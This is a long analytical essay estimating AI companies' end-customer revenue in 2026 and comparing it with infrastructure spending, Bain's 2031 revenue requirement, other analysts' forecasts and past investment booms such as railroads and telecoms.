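Microsoft is OpenAI's cloud provider, sales partner and shareholder, and also sells its own AI products. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter, about 11% of the total. *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), from the German site dasTECHNO, reports $24.1 billion for the fiscal year that ended in June. OpenAI has to recover that money from its own customers, so none of it counts as end-customer revenue.

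Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the third quarter, up 48% in a year, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. The increase of nearly $11 billion is not a reliable measure of demand for AI, because Azure sells all kinds of cloud computing and much of the growth could be rent from OpenAI.

Microsoft's AI revenue from customers other than OpenAI has to be estimated. In June 2026 Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter that considers AI a bubble, cited a run rate of $37 billion for Microsoft's whole AI business. It guessed that at most $8 billion of this came from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and most of the rest from computing for OpenAI. The share given in Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, would leave about $11 billion from other customers.

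The number of Copilot users leads to a similar estimate. Open Magazine's *Microsoft Profit Jumps 31% to $35.8 Billion as AI, Cloud Drive Growth* reports 30 million seats for the version that works with Microsoft's office software. At the original list price of $30 a month, those seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. Actual revenue is probably lower, because large customers usually negotiate discounts and Microsoft did not have 30 million seats all year.

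These estimates are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's recalculated run rate, which implies that cloud partners keep $20 billion a year from selling its models. Microsoft's $11 billion should include most of that money as well as Copilot revenue, yet it is much smaller. Sales may have grown a lot between the spring and September, and other partners may have made some of them. Still, the extra $15 billion for partner sales belongs only in a high estimate.

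Google Cloud had revenue of $24.8 billion in the second quarter, up 82%, according to *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud* (Moyo, 2026). That figure also includes ordinary cloud computing and rent from AI developers. In a published estimate, the investment firm Viola Group assumed roughly $15 billion a year for Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

One of Amazon's most visible AI products is Anthropic's Claude, which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells to businesses through a service called Bedrock. Anthropic already counts the full price of those sales as revenue, so adding AWS's receipts would count them twice. The rent Anthropic pays AWS is a separate overlap. The remaining Amazon revenue to count comes from its own models and assistants and from other developers' models that it resells.

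### Smaller developers, software companies and China

OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 89% of all AI startups' revenue in the spring of 2026, according to The Information, as cited by Where's Your Ed At. If that share held all year, the other startups would bring in $11 billion to $12 billion. Many of them sell applications that run on Claude or OpenAI's models, though, so part of their revenue goes to the two larger companies. A coding assistant that charges $20 and pays Anthropic $10 adds only $10 to the total, because Anthropic's revenue already includes the other $10. Subtracting a quarter to a half of the startups' sales to avoid this double counting leaves $5 billion to $9 billion.

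AI revenue is harder to measure at established software companies because they often add AI to products customers already buy. If a company raises the price of its accounting program from $100 to $110 when it adds an AI assistant, AI has brought in $10, or possibly nothing if the price would have gone up anyway. The company could still describe the whole $110 as AI revenue.

Revenue in China is the most uncertain part of the count. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download and run, so a heavily used model may earn its developer very little. Chinese cloud companies also rent out computing power, which raises the same overlap problem as in the United States. The high total below includes guesses of $10 billion for Chinese companies and another $10 billion for Amazon and established software companies outside China. Each guess is about the size of Copilot's revenue.

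### A low and a high total for 2026

| Source of revenue | Low, billions of dollars | High, billions of dollars | Basis | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50 | 58 | Booked for nine months, then estimated | Suppliers' sales to Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 35 | 37 | Reported for nine months, then estimated from run rates | Suppliers' sales to OpenAI |
| Partners' share of OpenAI sales | 0 | 15 | Run rate in September, applied to the year | OpenAI's own share |
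| Microsoft's AI products | 6 | 9 | Run rate (low) or seats at list price (high) | A fifth, for model developers |
| Other AI startups | 5 | 9 | Estimated from their share of startup revenue | A half (low) or a quarter (high), for models they buy |
| Google's Gemini | 0 | 15 | Viola's assumption | Cloud rent and sales of Claude |
| Amazon and other established software companies | 0 | 10 | Guess | Models they buy or resell |
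| Chinese companies | 0 | 10 | Guess | Cloud rent |
| Total | 96 | 163 | | |

The low total is almost certainly too low because it leaves out sales by Google, Amazon and Chinese companies, for which any figure would be a guess. It has no separate line for partner sales of OpenAI's models, since Microsoft's share of those should already be in the estimate for Microsoft. The high total could still be too low if established software companies have persuaded customers to pay much more for AI features than the table allows.

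Anthropic and OpenAI make up nearly 90% of the low total and 58% of the high one, so most of the evidence for end-customer revenue comes from two companies. Anthropic's share has grown quickly, and its quarterly revenue is now more than ten times what it was a year earlier.

### Why published totals differ

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and OpenAI had about $22.4 billion. Together, that is nearly the roughly $60 billion that the newsletter Where's Your Ed At projected in June for the full year. The two companies' combined quarterly revenue rose from $18 billion to $27 billion just after the newsletter argued that AI's growth was slowing.

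Viola estimates AI revenue at $70 billion or more as of April 2026, including $25 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. These must be annualized run rates, since Anthropic booked less than $5 billion in the first quarter. Viola assumes that Gemini's revenue is in the same range as the other two, which would make the total at least $80 billion, but a total of $70 billion leaves only $15 billion for Gemini. Viola calls this revenue "consumer AI", even though it includes what businesses pay for Claude.

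Gartner's November forecast for 2026 includes about $1.2 trillion of AI spending outside infrastructure, at least seven times the high total above. Nearly half is for services, and consultants keep most of that money, so little of it reaches the owners of data centers. Another $458 billion is for software, and Gartner probably counts the full price of many programs that have only some AI features.

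Gartner's categories closest to what Anthropic and OpenAI sell look too small. Gartner expects spending of $28 billion on AI models and $30 billion on agents and assistants in 2026, or $58 billion together, but the two companies alone should have revenue of at least $85 billion that year. Gartner presumably counts some of their sales under software or another category, so its figure for AI models is not a good estimate of AI developers' revenue.

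### When suppliers invest in their customers

Some of the companies that sell computing power to AI developers also invest in them. Critics call these deals circular because a supplier's money can come back to it as revenue.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon had recently invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more. Amazon's existing stake was worth about $74 billion on paper. Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum at $110 billion, which Anthropic must pay as Amazon delivers the capacity, even if it doesn't use it.

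Even if Anthropic spent all $25 billion of Amazon's new money on Amazon's services, it would need at least another $85 billion from customers or other investors to meet its spending commitment. Amazon is therefore paying for less than a quarter of its own future sales to Anthropic.

Whether such a deal inflates revenue depends on where the developer gets the money to pay. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which uses the money to rent $10 billion of servers from the cloud company. The cloud company can report $10 billion of revenue, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer instead pays the rent from $12 billion in sales of AI products, its customers are funding the cloud company's revenue, and the developer can spend the investment on something else.

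Customers' and investors' money goes into the same bank account, so outsiders can't trace individual dollars, but they can check whether a developer's business brings in enough cash to cover its bills. Anthropic's business did in the first nine months of 2026, with positive operating cash flow of $6.6 billion, according to Sacra. OpenAI is in a much weaker position. In the third quarter, it earned about $10 billion from all its customers and generated about the same amount of revenue for Microsoft, and it had other costs too. It must have used investors' money to pay some of what it owed suppliers, or delayed paying them. The amount it owed Microsoft rose from $6 billion to $7.2 billion during the quarter.

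The $10 billion overstates how much final users currently pay for AI computing at Microsoft, but that doesn't mean Microsoft financed the purchases itself. OpenAI has many investors, and their money is new to Microsoft even though it doesn't come from OpenAI's customers. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had just raised the first $11 billion of a new funding round, about enough to cover its adjusted operating loss for one quarter.

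The $96 billion and $163 billion totals leave out what developers pay their suppliers, so circular deals do not inflate them. The exception would be an investor buying a developer's products only to make the developer's sales look better. An investor can also be an ordinary customer, as Microsoft is when it uses Anthropic's models in its products. Those purchases should be counted only once, either as Anthropic's sales or as part of what Microsoft's customers pay.

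Rising valuations can affect profit without affecting revenue. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, companies that own a stake may report a gain. Anthropic itself reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of its convertible notes and similar financing, not from money spent running the business.

The larger risk for suppliers is that they rely on the same few developers for future sales. Anthropic has committed to $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than its third-quarter run rate of $68 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. If enough of them did, cloud companies could lose revenue that they already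 treat as committed.

### Revenue and spending in the same year

The ratio of spending to revenue in 2026 depends on which companies' spending is counted. The table uses the three spending estimates from earlier sections.

| Infrastructure spending in 2026 | Spending per dollar of revenue, high total | Spending per dollar of revenue, low total |
|---|---|---|
| $585 billion, the five hyperscalers' estimated AI spending | $3.60 | $6.10 |
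| $780 billion, a possible worldwide total | $4.80 | $8.10 |
| $1 trillion, Gartner's forecast after rough adjustments | $6.10 | $10.40 |

The middle row corresponds to a capital intensity of about 480% to 810%, while Bain assumes 25% for 2031. By Bain's rule, the industry is about $3 trillion short of the revenue it needs in 2026, but much of the equipment bought that year will earn most of its revenue later.

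A fairer comparison is between revenue and the yearly cost of the equipment. Suppose that the five hyperscalers spent $330 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and $585 billion in 2026, that they spread their purchases evenly through each year, and that everything they bought lasts five years. Depreciation in 2026 is then about $125 billion. A 10% return on the average net stock adds $53 billion, which brings the yearly cost to roughly $177 billion. If computing makes up half of the final price, customers would have to pay about $350 billion a year to cover that.

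On this basis, 2026 revenue is between 27% and 46% of what the hyperscalers' recent purchases require. Counting data centers that have not opened yet raises the required revenue, while leaving out everything bought before 2025 and all spending by other companies lowers it. The shortfall is about $190 billion to $260 billion a year, compared with $3 trillion under Bain's rule.

### Revenue in 2026 and the requirement for 2031

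Bain's $6 trillion requirement for 2031 is 37 to 63 times the estimated revenue for 2026. The return-based estimate of $3.8 trillion for the same spending is 23 to 39 times that revenue. Even the $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion that Bain forecasts from existing kinds of AI product is seven to 19 times present revenue. These multiples measure how far sales have to grow over five years, not how much the industry is losing now.

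Dividing Bain's $1.5 trillion of spending by 2026 revenue gives a ratio of between nine and 16, about twice the ratio for 2026 alone. The higher ratio includes five years of growth in spending but none in revenue, so it would look alarming even for an industry whose sales were about to exceed its costs.

Anthropic's recent growth shows how large this kind of error can be. Its compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but only 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The opposite mistake is to divide a full year's spending by a run rate from December, which makes the ratio look better than it was for most of the year.

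### Gains that do not appear as AI sales

The revenue totals leave out what technology companies earn by using AI in their existing businesses. A dollar of these gains counts for more than a dollar of AI sales, as the previous section explained. With the hyperscalers' capital charge at $177 billion for 2026, AI sales would cover $48 billion to $82 billion of it, leaving $95 billion to $129 billion for other gains to cover. That is about 5% to 6% of the five companies' combined revenue of around $2 trillion. An improvement of that size is large but not absurd, especially for companies that sell a lot of advertising.

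Company accounts rarely show whether better AI has increased revenue. Microsoft's revenue from search and news advertising, after subtracting what it pays other companies for traffic, rose 12% in the third quarter, according to dasTECHNO. Better AI could have caused some of the increase, but so could higher prices or more users. A company can test the effect more clearly by having a new AI system choose the advertisements for some users while the old system chooses them for the rest. If the first group buys 3% more, the new system probably caused the difference. The company must still calculate the extra profit and subtract the cost of the computing.

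Internal savings are also difficult to measure. When programmers work faster, the company benefits financially only if it hires fewer people, pays contractors less or sells something it otherwise could not have made. Hours saved are therefore weaker evidence of savings than a lower wage bill. The same gain can also be counted twice, as lower development costs and as higher sales of the products the programmers finished.

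Evidence from AI developers' customers is mixed at best. Where's Your Ed At reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in one quarter, and that its chief operating officer found the spending harder to justify because the company couldn't link it to useful new features. Uber then limited spending to $1,500 a month per user. The newsletter looks for bad news about AI, so Uber may not be typical. But it quotes a KPMG survey in which only 26% of companies had a comprehensive view of their AI costs, and 22% saw those costs only after the bill arrived or not at all. Companies that don't know these costs can't reliably say how much AI saves them.

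## Whether revenue could catch up by 2031

By 2031, AI revenue could plausibly reach the $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year that Bain expects from existing kinds of product. That would require growth of roughly 50% to 80% a year from the 2026 level, and the leading developers are now growing much faster. To reach $6 trillion, sales would have to more than double every year for five years, and about half of that revenue would have to come from products that nobody sells yet.

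### Where Bain expects the money to come from

Dina and 金融界 both report how Bain divides the $6 trillion.

| Source of revenue | By 2031, billions of dollars a year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | 200–400 | Forecast |
| Business use, mainly in software development, sales, marketing, customer service and IT | 1,000–1,400 | Forecast |
| Advertising in chatbots and AI search | 100–200 | Possible addition |
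| Self-driving vehicles, drones and other autonomous machines | 400 | Possible addition |
| Simulation and robots, which Bain calls physical AI | 900 | Possible addition |
| New products | About 3,000 | What is left to find |
| Total | 5,600–6,300 | |

The first two rows make up Bain's forecast of $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion. Bain measures its $4.2 trillion gap from the top of that range; measured from the bottom, the gap would be $4.8 trillion. The next three rows add $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion, which leaves a gap of $2.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion. Bain's "about $3 trillion" for new products is therefore the amount they would have to earn to close the gap, not an estimate of what anyone would pay for them.

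Bain's examples are drug discovery that makes treatments for rare diseases affordable to develop, mental health support at any hour, better materials for batteries and chips, and automated scientific research. 金融界 estimates only the unmet demand for mental health support, at billions of dollars. A thousand products that each earned $3 billion a year would fill the gap. Bain's *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026) places 75% of AI's opportunity and disruption in innovation and competitive shifts rather than productivity, but over a period that runs to 2035, four years after 2031.

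Some of the named additions may not be new revenue. Bain's consumer forecast already includes advertising, so it could overlap with the figure for chatbots and search. If chatbots replace much of web search, as Bain suggests, much of their advertising revenue will come out of Google's existing sales. Google would then have paid for new data centers to keep revenue it already had. The $400 billion for autonomous machines may include the price of new cars and trucks, which Bain mentions along with robotaxi services. If it does, most of that money would go to carmakers rather than to the owners of data centers.

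### The $900 billion from simulation and robots

Bain gets the $900 billion by assuming that AI cuts research and manufacturing costs by 10% in industries such as cars, electronics, chips, aerospace and defense. Factories would waste less material and reach full production sooner. If the $900 billion is the saving itself, it implies that those industries spend about $9 trillion a year on research and manufacturing.

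AI suppliers can expect to collect only part of what manufacturers save. A carmaker that saves $100 million with simulation software has no reason to pay $100 million for it, since it would be no better off and would have taken on the risk of a new system. If suppliers could charge a quarter of what their customers save, the $900 billion in savings would bring them $225 billion in revenue, and Bain's gap would widen by $675 billion. For suppliers to collect the full $900 billion at that rate, AI would have to cut costs by 40%.

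Suppliers could get more than a quarter where a manufacturer has no alternative, and robot makers would also earn money from selling the machines. But competition among suppliers would lower the price, and competing manufacturers would pass part of their savings on to customers. Much of the benefit would then go to people who buy cars and phones instead of becoming revenue that could pay for data centers.

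### How fast revenue would have to grow

The previous section put end-customer revenue in 2026 at $96 billion to $163 billion, with a midpoint of about $130 billion. The table shows the growth needed in each of the five years to 2031.

| Revenue in 2031 | From $96 billion | From $130 billion | From $163 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion, bottom of Bain's forecast | 66% | 56% | 49% |
| $1.8 trillion, top of Bain's forecast | 80% | 69% | 62% |
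| $2.8 trillion, return-based requirement while spending is still growing | 96% | 85% | 77% |
| $3.8 trillion, return-based requirement once spending levels off | 109% | 96% | 88% |
| $6 trillion, Bain's requirement | 129% | 115% | 106% |

Growth of 115% a year is about 21% a quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of $10.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $18.3 billion in the second and $27 billion in the third, so they grew by 76% and then by 48%. Both rates are far higher than even the $6 trillion requires. The two companies have also already secured much of their growth for 2027. If their quarterly revenue stayed at its fourth-quarter 2026 level throughout 2027, their revenue for the year would still be 39% to 67% higher than in 2026, because revenue was much lower in early 2026.

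This growth would be hard to sustain for five years. The percentage rate has already dropped, although the amount the two companies add each quarter rose from $7.9 billion in the second quarter to $8.7 billion in the third. If they kept adding $9 billion a quarter, they would earn about $800 billion in 2031. Other companies would have to earn another $400 billion for the total to reach the bottom of Bain's forecast.

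Growth will probably slow by more than that in some years and less in others, but small differences in how quickly it slows have a large effect on revenue by 2031. Suppose industry revenue starts at $130 billion and triples in 2027, which for Anthropic and OpenAI would mean growing a little under 30% a quarter, and that the growth rate then shrinks every year.

| Change in the growth rate each year after 2027 | Growth in 2031 | Revenue in 2031 |
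|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 13% | $1.6 trillion |
| Falls by a third | 40% | $3.8 trillion |
| Falls by a quarter | 63% | $6.2 trillion |

All three paths look the same until the end of 2027, so another year of very strong results would not show which requirement the industry will meet. In the last path, revenue would have passed $3 trillion before 2031 and would still have to grow by 63% that year, adding about $2.4 trillion in sales.

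### The two economists behind the Axios article

On September 30, the day after Bain published its report, Axios ran *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026). Its main source is *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), by two Stanford economists who think AI is in a financial bubble. They estimate that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it.

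Much of the equipment is less than a year old, so the difference, which Axios calls a gap of nearly $1 trillion, is not a loss of that size. But part of the $277 billion went on electricity and staff. Bernstein and Cummings account for both points with a discounted cash flow model, in which a dollar earned later is worth less than a dollar today. They find that the six companies need $2.4 trillion of revenue over the next six years to break even on what they have already spent, and $3.8 trillion to match the returns on their existing businesses.

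In the next year alone they would need $520 billion to $850 billion, or three to four and a half times their 2026 revenue, which implies 2026 revenue of about $180 billion. The post states that revenue must increase 13 to 45 times in six years. The lower multiple seems to compare six years of sales with one, since $2.4 trillion is 13 times $180 billion.

Peck overstates the requirement in Axios, writing that the companies' AI revenue has to grow three- or fourfold every year for a decade. Tripling the 2026 revenue of $180 billion ten times gives more than $10,000 trillion, roughly 90 times the size of the world economy. The post by Bernstein and Cummings gives much lower figures. Including the $5.7 trillion that the six companies are likely to spend from 2026 to 2030, it puts the revenue needed over ten years at $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion. That averages $1.3 trillion to $1.9 trillion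 a year, or seven to ten times the 2026 level. Revenue probably has to reach three or four times the 2026 level in 2027 and then keep rising.

A follow-up paper, *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), compares their work with other analysts' estimates collected by Callum Williams of The Economist. The estimates cluster around $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030. This is close to the $2.8 trillion that the return-based method gives for 2031 and at most half of Bain's $6 trillion. Bain's figure depends on its assumption that capital expenditure will be 25% of revenue.

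The analysts agree fairly well on how much revenue AI needs, but much less on its current revenue. The follow-up describes the target as five to six times what companies are making now, which implies a starting point of about $500 billion, not $180 billion. Reaching the target by 2030 would take annual growth of 50% to 57% from $500 billion, or 91% to 102% from $180 billion.

Peck also reports that a Goldman Sachs analysis found the hyperscalers' AI revenue was still below break-even, although the bank was more optimistic that they would eventually earn a return. Cummings told Axios that there were "trillions of dollars of profits" to be made, but not soon enough to justify the spending.

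### The case that revenue will catch up

The best evidence that revenue could catch up is recent growth. Anthropic grew twelvefold in a year while its losses almost disappeared. A year ago, it would have been reasonable to dismiss Bain's forecast for existing products because the largest developers were small and lost enormous sums. According to Bernstein and Cummings, Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and OpenAI lost $1.60, both more than double Uber's rate in 2016. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss had fallen to about three cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's adjusted loss was still $1.09, so the improvement is not general.

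Suppliers also hold large orders. *Who Pays for the AI Buildout?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Oracle has $638 billion in signed contracts that it has yet to fulfil, and that large AI contracts account for much of the recent increase in that total. Oracle needs outside money to fulfil them. In the fiscal year that ended in May, it spent nearly $56 billion on capital projects. Its operations brought in $32 billion, and it borrowed $46 billion.

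Orders like these make it more likely that Oracle will be paid, but they are weak evidence that AI will earn back what is spent on it, because most of the big buyers are AI developers. If a developer orders $100 billion of computing but sells only $60 billion of AI, who bears the loss depends on the contract. The $75 billion of hardware that Oracle's customers have prepaid or supplied themselves is stronger evidence, because they have already put that money at risk. It equals about 12% of the undelivered contracts.

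More capable agents could raise how much each customer spends. Customers often pay by the amount they use, and an agent that works on a program for several hours uses far more computing than a chatbot that answers a question. In September 2025, Bain found that most companies were still experimenting with agents and not ready to let them work unsupervised. Gartner now expects spending on agents and assistants to more than double in 2027, though only to $67 billion.

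Uber's spending limit, which the previous section described as a sign of disappointment, also shows how much a company may be willing to pay per employee. The limit of $1,500 a month allows each employee to use $18,000 of AI a year, 50 times the original list price of Microsoft's Copilot. If 100 million people spent that much, revenue would reach $1.8 trillion a year, while $6 trillion would require 333 million people. The smaller total no longer looks impossible, though few employees outside programming have a use for so much AI today, and average spending may be well below the limit.

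Revenue on this scale would have to come mostly from wages, because software budgets are too small. If wages make up about half of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion, $1.8 trillion is 3% of wages and $6 trillion is 10%. A business that pays an employee $80,000 a year might readily spend $5,000 a year on AI if that employee then did a tenth more work. Wages are a much larger source of revenue than any earlier kind of software could draw on, which is the main reason to take forecasts in the trillions seriously.

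### The case that it will not

So far, it is hard to see in labor statistics that companies are shifting spending from wages to AI. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Peter McCrory, who leads economic research at Anthropic, as writing in July that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Anthropic has a reason to reassure people about jobs, and AI could raise output without reducing employment. But if companies were already replacing hundreds of billions of dollars in wages with AI, there should be some trace of it. The absence of an effect is consistent with present revenue of $130 billion, which is only about 0.2% of the world's pay, but it doesn't support a forecast in which that share rises fifteenfold.

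Bernstein and Cummings also cite reports that companies are cutting back on AI spending and that large ones such as AT&T are moving more of their work to open-source models, which anyone can download without paying the developer. Those models still need computers to run on, so the switch hurts Anthropic and OpenAI more than data center owners. But it does reduce the total that customers pay, because the price no longer includes the developer's margin.

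Falling prices make the growth rates above harder to reach. If the price of a given amount of AI work halves every year, customers must buy twice as much for revenue to stay level, and 4.3 times as much for it to grow by 115%. Customers do find new uses for AI as it gets cheaper. McKinsey estimated in October that AI could produce $2.52 trillion a year of value in selected workplace tasks, but only $1.67 trillion if it cost 30% more, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026). Losing 34% of the value to a 30% cost increase suggests that many possible uses are only just worth paying for. Developers therefore can't close the revenue gap by charging more and have to rely on volume.

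Adoption may take longer than the chips last, and a chip's owner has only five years to earn back its cost. Bernstein and Cummings point out that electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged the factory around it. AI has spread faster than electric motors did because companies can buy a subscription in minutes, but reorganizing work around it may be just as slow.

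Investors seem to have come to a similar view about which companies make money from AI. 金融界 reports Bain's finding that the market value of hardware and chip companies, which sell equipment to the AI industry, grew by 24% a year from 2020 to 2026, compared with 6% for software companies, which would sell AI to everyone else.

How long revenue can take to catch up depends on how long those financing the spending will wait. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged in January that the risks to financial stability were moderate but that the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for earnings. By October, lenders had become more cautious. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, describes financiers who doubt that the spending can pay off. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports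 that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Borrowing varies a lot from month to month, so this 80% drop could be partly chance.

A shortage of credit would lower the revenue companies need, because under Bain's rule every $100 billion they don't spend on infrastructure reduces the required revenue by $400 billion. But they would also have less computing power to sell, which would limit sales growth. Sales would suffer less if existing data centers had spare capacity than if developers were already turning customers away.

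### Adding one percentage point to world growth

Kobie quotes Bain's argument that paying for the infrastructure sustainably "will require adding approximately 1% to the annual global GDP growth rate". This must mean one percentage point, as 金融界 reports, because a 1% relative increase would only raise a 3% growth rate to 3.03%.

If the world economy is worth $120 trillion in 2026 and would otherwise grow by 3% a year after inflation, it would reach $139 trillion in 2031. With 4% growth, it would reach $146 trillion. The extra $7 trillion a year is a little more than the $6 trillion of revenue that Bain says is needed. To produce only the missing $4.2 trillion, growth would have to rise by about 0.6 percentage points.

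This calculation assumes that AI companies collect nearly all of the extra output as revenue. If they collected a quarter of it and their customers kept the rest, filling a gap of $4.2 trillion would take almost $17 trillion of extra output in 2031. World growth would then have to rise by about 2.4 percentage points, to well over 5% a year.

The claim is also too strong because AI revenue doesn't have to come from growth. A company that cuts $1 million from its wage bill and spends the money on AI adds to AI revenue without adding to GDP. In principle, AI sellers could earn $6 trillion without faster growth if about 4% of everyone's spending shifted to AI from other things. The people who used to receive that money would be worse off, and the shift would meet strong resistance. The added percentage point of growth is best read as Bain's condition for paying for AI without taking trillions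 from somebody else. It would make the world economy grow a third faster. Quinn likewise concludes that AI has to open up new sources of growth, not just raise productivity.

### The 250 million jobs

The headline of Collins's October 15 TechRadar article, which put infrastructure costs at $1.5 trillion so far, called replacing 250 million jobs "the only way to solve" a $2.5 trillion problem. The numbers almost certainly come from *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (Ivezic, 2026), which Marin Ivezic published on PostQuantum on September 26. On October 16, Blake (2026) credited the analysis to Ivezic in *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs*.

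Ivezic starts from $2.5 trillion, the yearly revenue that AI companies would need to justify present spending. This is in line with the other analysts' estimates for 2030. Dividing it by a salary of $100,000 gives 25 million jobs. Reaching 250 million jobs requires another assumption, that AI companies keep only a tenth of the value they create. For the companies to earn $2.5 trillion, their customers must then save $25 trillion, which is the pay of 250 million people at that salary. Ivezic gives both numbers in the summary and explains that the answer depends on the share AI companies keep. Blake's summary leaves out the share and equates $2.5 trillion with 250 million jobs at $100,000 each, which is wrong by a factor of ten.

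| Share of the savings that AI companies keep | Jobs at $100,000 for $2.5 trillion of revenue | Jobs at $100,000 for Bain's $6 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 million | 600 million |
| 25% | 100 million | 240 million |
| 50% | 50 million | 120 million |
| 100% | 25 million | 60 million |

A share of 100% is unrealistic for the same reason as in manufacturing, and 10% is possible if competition is fierce. The arithmetic doesn't determine which share is right, so the 250 million figure depends on a guess about bargaining power.

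The comparison with the 159 million people on American payrolls is also misleading, because AI companies sell to the whole world. A worldwide count would have to use a salary typical of workers worldwide, most of whom earn far less than $100,000. At $20,000 each, the headline's $25 trillion in annual savings would require 1.25 billion jobs. This mainly shows that nobody could raise $25 trillion a year, about a fifth of everything the world produces, from wages alone.

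"Replacing" and "the only way" are the weakest parts of the headline. If ten employees each save a tenth of their time, they free up as much work as one job, but their employer may use that time to produce more instead of dismissing anyone. AI could also earn money by reducing waste, selling advertisements or creating new products. Most of the $6 trillion in Bain's breakdown comes from such sources. Ivezic's method helps readers picture how large $2.5 trillion is, but it cannot predict how many people will lose their jobs.

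### Railways, electricity and telecoms

Building ahead of demand has happened before. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution by Columbia finance professor Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), estimates in its September draft that the United States will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, or about 3.6% of its GDP each year. The historical figures in the table come from the March draft.

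| Investment boom in the United States | Years | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI infrastructure | 2025–2032 | 3.6% (forecast) |

Only the AI figure is a forecast, and it was 2.8% in the March draft. It also assumes that developers will complete 183 GW in the United States by 2032, more than Bain expects the whole world to add by 2030. If many planned sites never open, AI's share could be closer to the railroads' share. The older figures are uncertain too. Parekh gives 2.2% for railroads, 0.5% for electrification and 1.1% for telecoms, and describes these as peaks, although two of the three are lower than Van Nieuwerburgh's averages.

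Railroad companies laid track across thinly settled country and counted on farms and towns to follow. The towns came, but often after the loans were due. The bank Jay Cooke & Company failed in 1873 while financing the Northern Pacific, and the railroad went bankrupt two years later. Its bondholders and shareholders bore the losses, but workers completed the line in 1883 and trains ran on it for generations.

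Electric utilities had steadier income because households and factories paid every month. Investors lost money mainly on the holding companies that owned the utilities and had built up layers of debt. Samuel Insull's group collapsed in 1932, during the Depression, and wiped out many small shareholders, but its power stations kept running.

The telecoms boom is the closest parallel to AI. Companies laid fiber-optic cable for internet traffic that grew quickly, but less quickly than they had assumed. Better equipment also let each fiber carry far more data, so the price of capacity collapsed just as the new cables opened. Global Crossing and WorldCom both filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Other companies later bought the cables cheaply and used them to carry the video and cloud services that the original owners had hoped for. AI chips are improving in a similar way, and each new generation lowers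 the price that owners of older chips can charge.

In all three cases the demand forecasts eventually proved right, but many of the people who had paid for the construction lost their money. The people who profited were often those who came later. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like the railroads' could let the dominant AI companies absorb their weaker rivals.

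Who would lose money this time depends on contracts that outsiders find hard to follow. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the financing of Hyperion, a data center of about 2 GW that Meta will use. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion toward a total cost of about $30 billion. Meta has agreed to five leases of four years each but can leave at the end of any of them. If it does, the owners sell the site, and Meta must cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. The lenders therefore depend on Meta's finances more than on AI revenue, and Meta carries a risk that doesn't appear among its debts. The rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets.

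AI infrastructure is also less certain to remain in use after a bust than track or cable was. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200 MW campus costs $8.2 billion, with $2.6 billion for the building and its power supply and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. A later owner could use the building and power connection for decades, but most of the equipment would be worth little after five or six years, whether or not anyone had found a profitable use for it.
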